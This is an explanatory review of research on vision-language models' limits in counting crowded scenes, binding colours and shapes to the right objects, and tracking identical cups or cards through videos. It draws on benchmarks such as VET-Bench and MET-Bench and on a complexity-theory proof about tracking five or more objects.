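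Models may get some counts right without using the picture. LLaVA-OneVision-72B answered 18.1% of the counting questions correctly without the paintings and 30.9% with them. Gavrikov and colleagues explain that small numbers are common answers, so a model can do fairly well by guessing them.

The models' wrong answers were usually too low. The researchers call the errors severe because accepting answers within 10% of the truth raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points. But for any count below ten, an answer that is off by one is more than 10% wrong. A tolerance of one or two objects would better test whether the models were close.

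The benchmark's best-known figure is o3's 19.6% on the hardest questions. Gavrikov and colleagues chose these 430 questions after running the models, counting a question as hard if at most 20% of the responses to it were correct. The average score on this group therefore had to be 20% or less. One strong model could still have done much better than the others, but o3 didn't, which shows that the models tended to fail on the same questions. The figure doesn't measure how well o3 handles crowded pictures in general. The 69.5% and the scores for each kind of question are more useful for that.

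### Models from 2026

Newer models count much better, but they differ widely. Jia and colleagues tested nine models in 2026, most of them at a low reasoning setting. The second column of the table shows the largest number of dots up to which a model's exact accuracy stayed at 80% or more. The other columns show exact accuracy on photographs.

| | Dots | Photographs with 2–10 objects | Photographs with 8–80 objects |
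| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% |

The figures for dots are rough. Claude's could be anywhere from 6 to 50, and Grok 4.20's from 3 to 20.

Every model saw the same 50 pictures of up to 60 dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number for all of them. It was exact on only about half of the photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Since it could count 60 separate dots, much of the gap must come from objects in photographs overlapping, varying in size or blending into the background.

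When models tagged objects in the photographs, they missed objects much more often than they counted them twice. For every 100 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 29 and tagged about two twice. These omissions fit the low counts in VisualOverload.

*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on photographs with mirrors and glass, where one cat may appear twice. The models struggled even to count every visible appearance, reflections included. Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 20% on average and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, by 25%, while people were off by 0.6%. The pictures contained only about 11 appearances on average.

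Lu and colleagues also asked roughly seven questions about each scene, such as how many cats there really are and how many are visible both directly and in a mirror. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered every question correctly for 13.4% of the scenes, GPT-6 Astra for 3.4% and people for 96%. If errors were independent, Gemini's 13.4% would correspond to answering about 75% of individual questions correctly. But people were scored the same way, so models were still clearly behind in October 2026.

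The newest scores come from *Vision Evals* (2026), a leaderboard run by Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon got 90.1% of the leaderboard's counting questions right, Claude Fable 5.2 got 86.5% and Gemini 4 Argon got 86.0%. Roboflow doesn't break the scores down by the number of objects in each picture, so they may mostly reflect pictures with only a few.

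### A gradual decline or a threshold

In Jia and colleagues' results for FSC-147 photographs, accuracy appears to fall gradually as the number of objects rises. If a model could count only up to some fixed number, its accuracy would stay high until that number and then drop suddenly. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B's results, with 40 photographs per column. The second row is the accuracy per object implied by the pⁿ formula at the middle of each range. The last row is the mean absolute error divided by the same middle value.

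| Objects in the photograph | 8–15 | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact accuracy | 60% | 27.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Implied accuracy per object | 96% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Mean absolute error | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| Error relative to the number of objects | 22% | 13% | 12% | 25% | 26% |

Exact accuracy falls about as much as it would if a model handled each object correctly 95% of the time, regardless of how many objects there were.

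A model that missed 5% of objects at random would be off by about 5% however many objects there were. Qwen3-VL-32B was off by much more, and its relative error doubled above 40 objects, which suggests that its errors had another cause. Some of its few exact answers in the fullest photographs were probably lucky estimates. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's relative error grew less, from about 12% in photographs with 16 to 40 objects to 16–19% in fuller ones. Fuller photographs also tend to contain smaller and more tightly packed objects, so the jump in Qwen's error doesn't show that it has a limit at 40 objects.

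Errors also grew gradually in simpler pictures. Sengupta and colleagues drew objects in different colours on plain backgrounds and measured the relative error as the number of objects increased in steps of about ten. Kimi-VL's error rose from 4% with fewer than ten objects to 9%, 11%, 17% and then 19% with 40 to 50. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rose from 8% to 40% over the same range, with the largest increase in the last step.

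The best models in the dot test seem to stay accurate over a long range before they decline. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect up to 60 dots and started to fail at around 150. But the test had only six pictures at each number above 60, so it is hard to tell whether the drop is sudden or gradual. The decline also starts at very different numbers for different models, and much sooner in photographs than in pictures of dots, so there is no general limit of 20 or any other number.

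The evidence that mixing object types causes failure is weaker than the evidence for a gradual decline. The test with triangles, squares and circles increased the total number of shapes along with the number of kinds, and in SolidCount, variety helped. Mixing probably makes counting harder when a model has to count one kind and ignore the rest, as when counting the cyclists in a street full of pedestrians. In Jia and colleagues' pictures, adding blue dots lowered accuracy when models were counting only the red ones.

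## Matching the right attribute to the right object

A model needs only the colour of each dot to count red dots among blue ones. Questions about people on a street usually involve at least two attributes. For example, to say what the woman in the red coat is doing, a model has to find the red coat and report what the person wearing it is doing, not what the person beside her is doing.

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a green circle, and a model reports a green square and a red circle. Both colours and both shapes are right, but the model has paired them wrongly. Cognitive scientists call the task of keeping each object's attributes together the binding problem. People make the same mistake when they see a scene only briefly.

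### Why swaps happen

A model could rule out swaps of attributes between objects by having a separate internal code for every combination of attributes. Eight colours and eight shapes would take 64 codes, and nothing the model learned about red squares would help it with red circles. Having one code per colour and one per shape would take only 16. A model that has learned "red" from coats and cars can then recognise a red kite even if it has never seen one.

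But shared codes also make swaps possible. If a model represented a picture simply by adding up the codes for everything in it, the right and wrong descriptions above would be identical:

red + square + green + circle = green + square + red + circle

Real models keep more than this sum because visual tokens also carry information about position, but the models still have to use that information correctly. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that binding errors are a sign that models have learned shared codes, because a model with a separate code for every combination would have nothing to mix up.

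Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found more direct evidence of shared codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave the model pictures, each showing one coloured letter, and compared its internal representations of them. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes.

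### The 2024 binding study

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on flat drawings and rendered 3D scenes.

In the visual search task, the models had to say whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. In the easy version with drawings, the target was a green circle among red circles, so the models only had to check for green. All four models were right every time, however many circles there were. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the models had to find the colour and the shape in the same object. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

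The easy version shows that extra objects don't hurt performance when one colour is enough to answer the question. The hard version is more ambiguous, because every red L or green T is another chance to make a mistake, so accuracy can fall even if each letter is no harder to read. A model that mistook 1% of these letters for the target would raise a false alarm in 4% of target-free pictures with four letters and in 39% of those with fifty.

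Each picture in the counting task held 1 to 20 objects, which were either identical or differed in colour only, shape only, or both. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. Models did best when the objects differed in both colour and shape and worst when they were identical, which fits the later SolidCount results. But swapped colours can't explain errors with identical objects, because swapping the colours of two red squares changes nothing. The models must have had trouble telling the objects apart in some other way, such as by position.

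Campbell and colleagues asked four image generators, including DALL-E 3, for 1 to 10 copies of a food or animal and had people count the results. Accuracy again dropped sharply above five copies.

In the scene description task, the models had to list every object in a picture. The drawings had 10 to 15 objects, and the 3D scenes had 8 to 12. The score was the number of changes needed to turn a model's list into the correct one.

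### Measuring interference

For scene description, Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of interference by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X.

If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

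T = Σ (cᵢ − 1)(sᵢ − 1),

where cᵢ is the number of objects with the same colour as object i, including itself, and sᵢ is the number with the same shape. Here are two scenes with six objects each:

| Scene | Calculation | Triplets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A square, a circle and a triangle in red, and the same three shapes in green | 6 × (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) | 12 |
| Red square, green circle, blue triangle, yellow star, purple heart, black cross | 6 × (1 − 1) × (1 − 1) | 0 |

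Six red objects with six different shapes would also have no triplets, because exchanging the colours of two red objects makes no difference.

The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. Campbell and colleagues conclude that interference explains errors better than the number of objects does. The evidence for this central finding is weaker than their wording suggests, because errors also rose with the number of objects and the main text reports no statistical comparison of the two predictors. The two are hard to separate because adding objects usually adds triplets, although the researchers varied the range of colours and shapes to weaken that link.

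A later experiment by two of the same researchers allows a closer comparison. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of same-sized coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, then asked it to describe the remaining one. The triplet numbers below come from applying the formula to their designs, assuming an even spread of colours and shapes in the third row.

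| Objects | Colours and shapes | Triplets | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | all different | 0 | 99% |
| 9 | 3 colours, 3 shapes | 36 | 89% |
| 16 | 9 colours, 9 shapes | 12 to 14 | 79% |
| 16 | 4 colours, 4 shapes | 144 | 59% |

With the number of objects held constant, more overlap lowered accuracy by 10 points for nine objects and 20 points for sixteen, which is good evidence that overlap itself matters. But the number of triplets alone doesn't predict the results, because the model did worse on sixteen fairly distinct objects than on nine objects with about three times as many triplets. The number of objects also mattered, or perhaps the longer captions that came with more objects.

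Campbell and colleagues also tried splitting up the images in a visual analogy task with three pairs of objects. GPT-4V read all the features correctly in 85% of the problems when the pairs shared one image and in 100% when each pair had its own. Claude scored 100% both ways. Splitting reduces both the number of objects per image and the overlap between them, so the result doesn't show which caused GPT-4V's errors.

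### Asking about five objects at once

In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested something simpler than binding colours to shapes. Their benchmark, ROPE, marks five objects in a photograph with numbered red boxes, and the model has to choose the class of each from a list of 50. The researchers asked about all five in one prompt, then about each one in a separate prompt, using the same photographs so that only the number of objects in the question changed.

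The table shows accuracy per object on photographs from parts of the datasets that developers usually leave out of training. The first figure is for five objects together, and the second is for one object at a time.

| | Random mix of classes | All the same class | All different classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-13B | 28% / 43% | 63% / 72% | 8% / 23% |
| LLaVA-34B | 29% / 52% | 79% / 78% | 18% / 31% |
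| GPT-4V | 45% / 47% | 63% / 65% | 34% / 35% |
| GPT-4o | 63% / 63% | 80% / 80% | 54% / 54% |

Most of the open models did worse when they had to name five objects together, but GPT-4o did not. It did 10 to 15 points better on photographs from the training parts of the datasets. Part of the other models' drop in accuracy came from failing to follow the required answer format. So even in 2024, asking about more objects at once didn't always make a model less accurate.

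Models did much better when all five objects belonged to the same class than when they belonged to five different classes. This doesn't rule out interference between similar objects, because a model that confuses one apple with another still correctly answers "apple". The gap was about as large when the models saw one question at a time, so asking the questions together can't be the main cause. The photographs with five different classes may contain objects that are harder to name.

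Some of the scores were misleadingly high because the models repeated earlier answers. When Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA models the correct answers for the earlier objects, accuracy on same-class sets rose above 90%. They then tested sets with four objects of one class followed by one of another, such as four apples and an orange. Accuracy on the odd object fell almost to zero, because the models nearly always repeated the earlier answer. Accuracy on that object was about 19% when it came first and 23% when the models were asked only about it.

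ROPE's driving case is a single street scene from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The model made more errors when asked about the marked objects together than one at a time. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may expect cars, pedestrians and traffic lights to appear together, and so name one that isn't there. The scene is an illustration without scores, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

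### Binding errors in newer tests

Later work has repeated the visual search result, although not always on newer models. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) again used GPT-4o. When one feature identified the target, accuracy averaged 85% and didn't change with the number of distractors. When the target shared its features with the distractors, accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose (correlations of −0.24 to −0.27).

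Binding errors also occur in scenes with few people. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses film clips with one person in a red box and another in a blue box. One set of questions asks what the person in the blue box is doing and includes the other person's action as a wrong option. Scores on these questions ranged from 34% for LLaVA-Video-7B, not far above the chance level of 25%, to 68% for Qwen3.5-27B. Most models chose the other person's action more often than they would have by picking among the wrong options at random. Across all the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 67.6%, compared with 91.0% for people.

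*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to street scenes. It contains 529 groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars, cups or people, with questions about their colours or, for people, the colour of their upper clothing. A typical question is "What color is the leftmost car?" Others are about where the red car is, or what colour the car to its right is. An answer counts as misbinding if it is wrong but matches another member of the group. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 80% of the questions correctly, with a misbinding rate of 5.8%, and Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 82% correctly, with a misbinding rate of 9.3%. The five open models had an average misbinding rate of 19.8%.

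In about 80% of the misbindings, the wrong attribute belonged to an immediate neighbour. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of competition between neighbours. But the groups are small, mostly with three members, so the share would be around 60% even if models copied from other members at random. The models therefore do favour neighbours, but only modestly.

The researchers also cropped the pictures to the target object and asked a simpler question about it. The table compares results for questions that ask for the colour of a single target.

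| | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, crop | Misbinding, whole picture | Misbinding, crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9% | 68.1% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9% | 66.7% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.5% | 71.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2% | 71.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 did much better on the crops, so it probably did confuse objects with their neighbours. The newer models didn't improve. The crops removed most of the other objects, though parts of neighbouring ones sometimes remained, and Gemini's answers still matched another member of the group 9% of the time. A model that calls a dark blue coat black will sometimes match someone else's black coat by coincidence. The misbinding rate therefore overstates how often models swap attributes, perhaps by a lot for the strongest ones.

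Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, tested much denser scenes. In their benchmark, MIMO-Bench, the average target has 47.7 other objects of the same category around it, compared with 6.5 in MME-RealWorld, counted the same way. The models tested included Gemini and GPT-5 models, and the best score on attribute questions about real photographs was about 53% without special help.

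Many of these errors probably come from failing to find the target. One of the benchmark's descriptions requires a model to start from a woman beside a trolley with a pink poster, find the second-nearest person to her, and then the second-nearest woman to that person. Marking the target on the picture raised accuracy by about 15.5 points on average. Greying out or removing similar objects raised it further, which suggests that these objects interfere even when the model doesn't have to work out a long description.

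### How models keep objects apart internally

The pairing of attributes could get lost in the image encoder or later, in the language model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of it an encoder keeps. They define binding information as

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where O records which combinations of colour and shape are in the picture, Z is the encoder's output and H is uncertainty in bits. H(O) is the uncertainty before seeing the output and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards.

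DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, was tested on drawings with 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. The uncertainty about which colour went with which shape was 39.9 bits. A small program trained to read the encoder's output recovered 36.8 bits, or 92%, from the features of the individual patches, but only 49% from the single token that summarises the whole picture. Vision-language models generally pass patch features to the language model, so most of the pairing information in simple drawings should reach the language model, although it may not use that information.

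Real crowds are harder because people block one another from view. In rendered scenes, Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that objects overlapped more. They used the summary token and an average of the patch features to recover binding information beyond what the features alone provided. They recovered 59% of it when overlap was lowest and 45% when it was highest.

Assouel and colleagues studied what happens next, inside the language model of Qwen2-VL-7B. They found that its middle layers represent the position of the object the model is about to describe, and its later layers use that position as a kind of label to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

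To check that the model relies on these labels, the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects without changing the picture. The swap made the model give the colour of the wrong object 93% to 99% of the time. The signals were weaker in pictures where objects shared features. Replacing them with stronger ones from pictures of distinct objects raised accuracy from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with sixteen. This recovered about half of the accuracy lost when objects shared features, so weak position signals cause some of the errors but probably not all. The experiment covers only one fairly small model.

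### Reasoning and training

If models lose track of which object is which, handling the objects one at a time should help. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this by training one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering, a method they call pointing.

Both the direct version and the pointing version learned to find a single target among 49 distractors almost perfectly. When pictures contained more than one target, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version kept its accuracy. For counting, both were trained on pictures with up to ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version dropped to 0%, while the pointing version still did well. The direct version had apparently learned shortcuts that worked only on pictures like its training pictures. Both struggled with real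 photographs, though pointing still helped with larger counts.

Asking a model to reason without such training is less reliable. Mundra and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts didn't consistently help. Xu and colleagues told open models to list every object and its colour before answering, which helps only if each entry is correct. This raised the accuracy of InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V by about two points each but lowered that of the other three, with LLaVA-1.5 dropping 23 points. In the 2024 search and counting tasks, Campbell and colleagues had already asked models to describe each object first, and the errors still occurred.

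### A prediction for streets

If interference causes errors, many similar pedestrians should be harder to describe than the same number of distinct objects. Suppose each of twelve pedestrians wears a coat in one of four colours and is walking, waiting or phoning, with each combination appearing once. Treating activity like shape in the formula gives 12 × (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 72 triplets, while twelve objects that share no features would have none.

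The prediction depends on the question. Similar pedestrians should cause little trouble for "Is anyone wearing red?", which involves only one attribute. "What is the person in the red coat by the door doing?" should be harder to answer if several people wear red coats. Naming each object's class might even be easier when every object is a pedestrian, because the answer is always the same. Same-class sets were also easier in ROPE.

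There seems to be no published test of this prediction on street scenes. InstaBind-Lite includes cars and people but has no matching pictures of distinct objects, and its results don't show whether larger groups are harder. Removing similar objects helped in MIMO-Bench, but that also reduces the total number of objects. A direct test could edit only the coat colours in photographs of pedestrians, making them similar in one version and different in another, while the number of people, their size and their overlap stay the same. The questions would have to identify people by position, since several people could share a coat colour.

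## Following identical objects through a video

In a photograph, a question can identify one of several similar pedestrians by position, such as "the person by the door". In a video people move, so a model may have to follow that person from frame to frame. This is often unnecessary because the person looks different from everyone else. If the person by the door is the only one in a red coat, the model can look for red in the last frame and ignore the frames in between. But if twelve pedestrians all wear the same grey coat, the model has to follow the person who started by the door, because the last frame doesn't show which one that was.

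The shell game tests this ability with very few objects. Someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups, swaps pairs of cups several times, and asks where the ball is.

### A game with three cups

Here is a game with five swaps. The letters are only for the reader, because on video the cups all look the same.

| Swap | Places that change | Cups from left to right | Ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
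| Start | | A B C | left |
| 1 | left and middle | B A C | middle |
| 2 | middle and right | B C A | right |
| 3 | left and middle | C B A | right |
| 4 | left and right | A B C | left |
| 5 | left and middle | B A C | middle |

Suppose a model mistakes the second swap for one between the left and middle cups, and so places the ball on the left instead of the right. Even if it reads the last three swaps correctly, it will answer "left" when the ball is in the middle. After one mistake, only another could bring the model back to the correct cup.

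If a model identifies each swap correctly with probability q, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two pairs, its chance of naming the right cup after n swaps is

1/3 + 2/3 × ((3q − 1)/2)ⁿ.

A model that identifies 90% of swaps correctly finds the ball 63% of the time after five swaps. At 80% it finds the ball 45% of the time, and at 60% it does so 34% of the time, which is practically chance. A model that scores near chance after five swaps may therefore still identify some swaps correctly.

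### How close together the frames must be

Models receive a video as separate frames. If a model got only one frame from before two identical objects swapped places and one from after, the frames would look the same and the model couldn't detect the swap.

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) gives a condition that rules out confusing one identical object with another: 2d < Δ, where d is the furthest any object moves between consecutive frames and Δ is the smallest distance between any two objects. For example, if cups never come closer than 20 cm to each other and move at most 8 cm between frames, the cup a viewer is following will be within 8 cm of its last position, and every other cup will be at least 12 cm from that position. If cups can move 12 cm between frames, another cup could be nearer.

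Each swap in Liu and Lee's videos takes two seconds, so a model that samples one frame per second gets two frames of it. They consider two frames the minimum for reading a swap without ambiguity, but this sampling rate doesn't meet their condition. A cup changing places with its neighbour covers about half the distance between them in a second, so 2d is at least as large as the gap. At that rate, a model can still detect which two cups are out of place and infer that they are swapping, but it can't follow either cup by continuity alone. The problem affects only models with low frame rates, since Liu and Lee used the highest rate each model supports, or its default.

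### VET-Bench

VET-Bench, a benchmark that Liu and Lee published in March 2026, contains videos of 50 cup games and 50 card games. In the card games, the model has to follow a queen of hearts after it turns face down. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and has three objects and five swaps. After the opening, no single frame shows which object is the target or which objects are swapping.

Liu and Lee tested 16 models, and all scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, got 34%. With 100 videos, chance variation can move a score by about nine points in either direction.

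They also varied the number of swaps. With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, because the ball stays where the opening frames show it. Accuracy dropped substantially after one swap and soon reached chance. A model that identified half of all swaps correctly would show this pattern, with 50% accuracy after one swap and 38% after two.

A third test used two to four objects. With two cups, every swap moves the ball to the other side, so a model only has to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Even so, the models did not do significantly better than guessing. Their accuracy was about a half with two objects, a third with three and a quarter with four. This drop matches the falling odds of a correct guess, so the score corrected for guessing is about zero in all three cases.

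These two tests are the most relevant to how the number of objects affects performance. The models failed with only two objects, and a single swap caused many errors, so the failure doesn't depend on a crowded scene. The results don't show that adding objects is harmless, though, because once a model is guessing, more objects can't lower its chance-corrected score any further.

The models' written answers partly show what went wrong. Several models gave only a final choice. Others described the shuffling in general terms or stated that the cups had returned to their original positions. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash listed individual swaps and updated the ball's position after each, but these often didn't match the swaps in the video. Both also reported swaps in videos that had none. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of those videos instead of the end, accuracy returned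 to nearly perfect.

### Shortcuts in the Perception Test

The Perception Test, an older benchmark of real recordings, also includes cup games in 189 of its 3,525 test videos. Liu and Lee found that models could answer many of the questions without tracking anything. Some clips use cups that look different from each other, some use transparent cups, and at least two end with someone lifting the cups.

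Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 36% of the 107 questions whose clips had no such shortcuts. It scored 31% on the 65 whose clips showed three identical cups and at least one swap. The table compares five models on those 65 clips and on VET-Bench.

| | VET-Bench | Perception Test, 65 clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 34% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 34% | 42% |
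| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 30% | 40% |
| Random guesses | 33% | 33% |

Liu and Lee contrast Gemini 3 Pro's 31% with its 80% on "the full dataset", which probably means the whole Perception Test, including questions that have nothing to do with cups. Gemini got 39 of the 107 filtered questions right. If each clip has one question, even a perfect score on the other 82 clips would bring it to only 64% on all 189. So the drop from 80% to 31% probably reflects a change of task as well as the removal of shortcuts.

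The 31% score still shows that the failure isn't limited to computer-generated videos. With 65 clips, a score near 33% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so some of the models may have a modest ability that this sample is too small to detect.

### Reading the swaps and combining them

To find the ball, a model has to recognise each swap and then combine the swaps in order. In *MET-Bench*, Cohen and Mooney (2026) tested these steps separately. They told models in words where the ball started, then gave them ten swaps, either as text or as ten pictures that each showed which cups changed places.

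| | Swaps as text | Swaps as pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 98% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, told to think step by step | 100% | 77% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99% |

Intermediate steps greatly improved scores even when the swaps were described in plain text. Without examples or an instruction to reason, all nine models in one comparison scored between 31% and 35% on the text version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 35% to 100% when Cohen and Mooney prompted it to think step by step.

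The older models had difficulty with pictures even though they could recognise them. GPT-4o identified the swap in every picture when it saw them one at a time. Its success rate at finding the ball rose from 37% to 98% when it first converted all ten pictures to text and then worked from the text. Cohen and Mooney conclude that visual reasoning, more than perception, limits the models.

That conclusion holds for pictures designed to make each swap obvious. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the ball every time in this test, but Liu and Lee report that it scored near chance on VET-Bench. Since it could combine ten swaps perfectly when the pictures made them obvious, its main problem with the videos must have been identifying the swaps from the movement.

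MET-Bench also includes chess, which involves many more entities. A model gets a starting board in text and ten moves as pictures, and has to write out the final board. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.5% of the squares right, compared with 75% for repeating the opening position of a game. A board can hold 32 pieces, so a strong model can track many entities if each picture makes the change clear. Chess is also common in these models' training data, and most pieces stay in place over ten moves.

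Longer sequences were harder. In Cohen and Mooney's comparison, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than guessing with 20 pictured swaps. The comparison did not include the two newest models in the table, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

*VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) includes videos of cups swapping places, with arrows drawn on the frames to mark which cups are moving. Other tasks use sliding number puzzles and piles of cards, and some questions ask what would happen after further moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people.

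Having more items to track made the task moderately harder. Half of the benchmark's videos use boards of nine squares or a single set of items, such as one pile of cards, and the other half use boards of sixteen squares or two sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 60% on the smaller versions to 52% on the larger ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 30% to 24%. Longer sequences had a similar effect, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 58% on videos with five to nine operations and 54% on those with ten to fourteen.

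Models have since improved on this benchmark. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 77.8% for Seed2.0 Pro, above the human score, and 59.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Doubao-Seed-2.0, from the same family as Seed2.0 Pro, scored 30% on VET-Bench, so a high score on videos with arrows does not guarantee that a model can follow the objects without them.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, also trace most failures to perception. They described each step of simple rendered videos, such as one of a rolling die, in text. The best models answered perfectly when given the text. When given the videos, they did clearly worse even on five-second clips, and no better than guessing on clips longer than ten seconds.

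Yu and colleagues then slowed the five-second videos to a fifth of their speed, in case Gemini 3.1 Pro was missing events between frames. Its score rose only from 51.4% to 53.6%. Always giving the most common answer would score 39.2%. But some slowed events last only one second, so sampling one frame per second can still capture just one frame of each. Low frame rates may therefore explain more of the failure than this small gain suggests.

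### The theorem about five or more objects

Combining swaps is also a problem in complexity theory, which studies how the computation a task needs grows with the size of its input. Liu and Lee consider a yes-or-no version of tracking, where the task is to decide whether every object in a video of k identical objects ended up in its original place. They prove that this problem is NC¹-complete for any fixed k of five or more.

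NC¹ is a class of problems defined by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the number of gates a signal has to pass through one after another. Three classes matter here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow only moderately (polynomially) with the input:

- AC⁰: the depth stays the same however long the input is. Each gate can check whether all of its inputs are true, or whether any of them is.
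- TC⁰: the depth also stays the same, but gates can take a majority vote among their inputs.
- NC¹: each gate has at most two inputs, and the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of layers.

A problem is NC¹-complete if it belongs to NC¹ and every other problem in NC¹ can be translated into it by a very simple computation, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

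The proof has two parts. The first shows that tracking is no harder than the problems in NC¹. If the frames are close enough together, each pair of neighbouring frames determines which object went where. A circuit can combine these movements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one remains. Combining 1,024 movements takes ten rounds, and combining 2,048 takes eleven.

The second part shows that tracking is at least as hard as deciding whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five items restores the original order, a problem known to be NC¹-complete. Liu and Lee turn each swap into a short piece of video in which one object passes above its neighbour. Any method that could track the objects through every such video could also solve the swap problem.

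Earlier research showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than a TC⁰ circuit if it answers immediately. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but this is unproven. If they are right, no such model can follow five identical objects correctly through videos of every length. Writing intermediate steps gets around the limit because the model runs through all its layers again for each token, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the video.

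The proof of hardness doesn't explain the failures on VET-Bench. With two cups, the problem reduces to whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a TC⁰ circuit can compute. The proof doesn't cover three or four cups either. It also concerns videos of unlimited length, while VET-Bench has five swaps, and after a single swap there is nothing to combine. Gemini 3 Pro wrote out intermediate steps and still scored at chance.

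The theorem puts tracking five objects and tracking fifty in the same complexity class, so it doesn't imply that crowds are harder than small groups. The difficulty comes from the length of the video, and the objects' appearance matters more than their number. Liu and Lee note that if every object looks different, the task becomes a search for a matching object, which belongs to AC⁰.

A task that a model can do in principle can still be hard to learn. Liu and Lee trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup games, giving it only the correct final answers. After 60 passes through the data, it was still guessing. One likely reason is that training can't reward gradual progress in this game. A model that identifies four of the five swaps but has no information about the fifth still has to choose among three equally likely cups. The experiment used one small model and few videos, so it doesn't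 show that such training always fails.

Liu and Lee suggest that people do the task by moving their eyes, which would work like a written chain of thought. But eye movements can't be essential, because the students in Pylyshyn and Storm's 1988 experiment followed up to five identical crosses while looking at the centre of the screen.

### Writing out the path

Molmo2, an open model trained on object tracking, can write out an object's position every half second. Liu and Lee found that when they asked it where the ball was, it named a cup without first writing out the ball's positions, and was right about as often as random guessing would be.

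They therefore trained it to write the path first and answer afterwards. In one cup game, the trained model wrote 25 positions for the cup with the ball, including these:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal position (0 = left edge, 1,000 = right edge) | 216 | 369 | 502 | 502 | 349 | 217 | 369 | 505 |

The cup moves from left to middle, stays there while the other two swap, goes back to the left and returns to the middle. The model only has to read the last position to answer "middle".

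Liu and Lee trained the model without videos, using 300 written examples with invented paths. They trained it only on the final answer so that it would keep its existing tracking ability. The training took three minutes on one processor and raised accuracy on VET-Bench to 91%.

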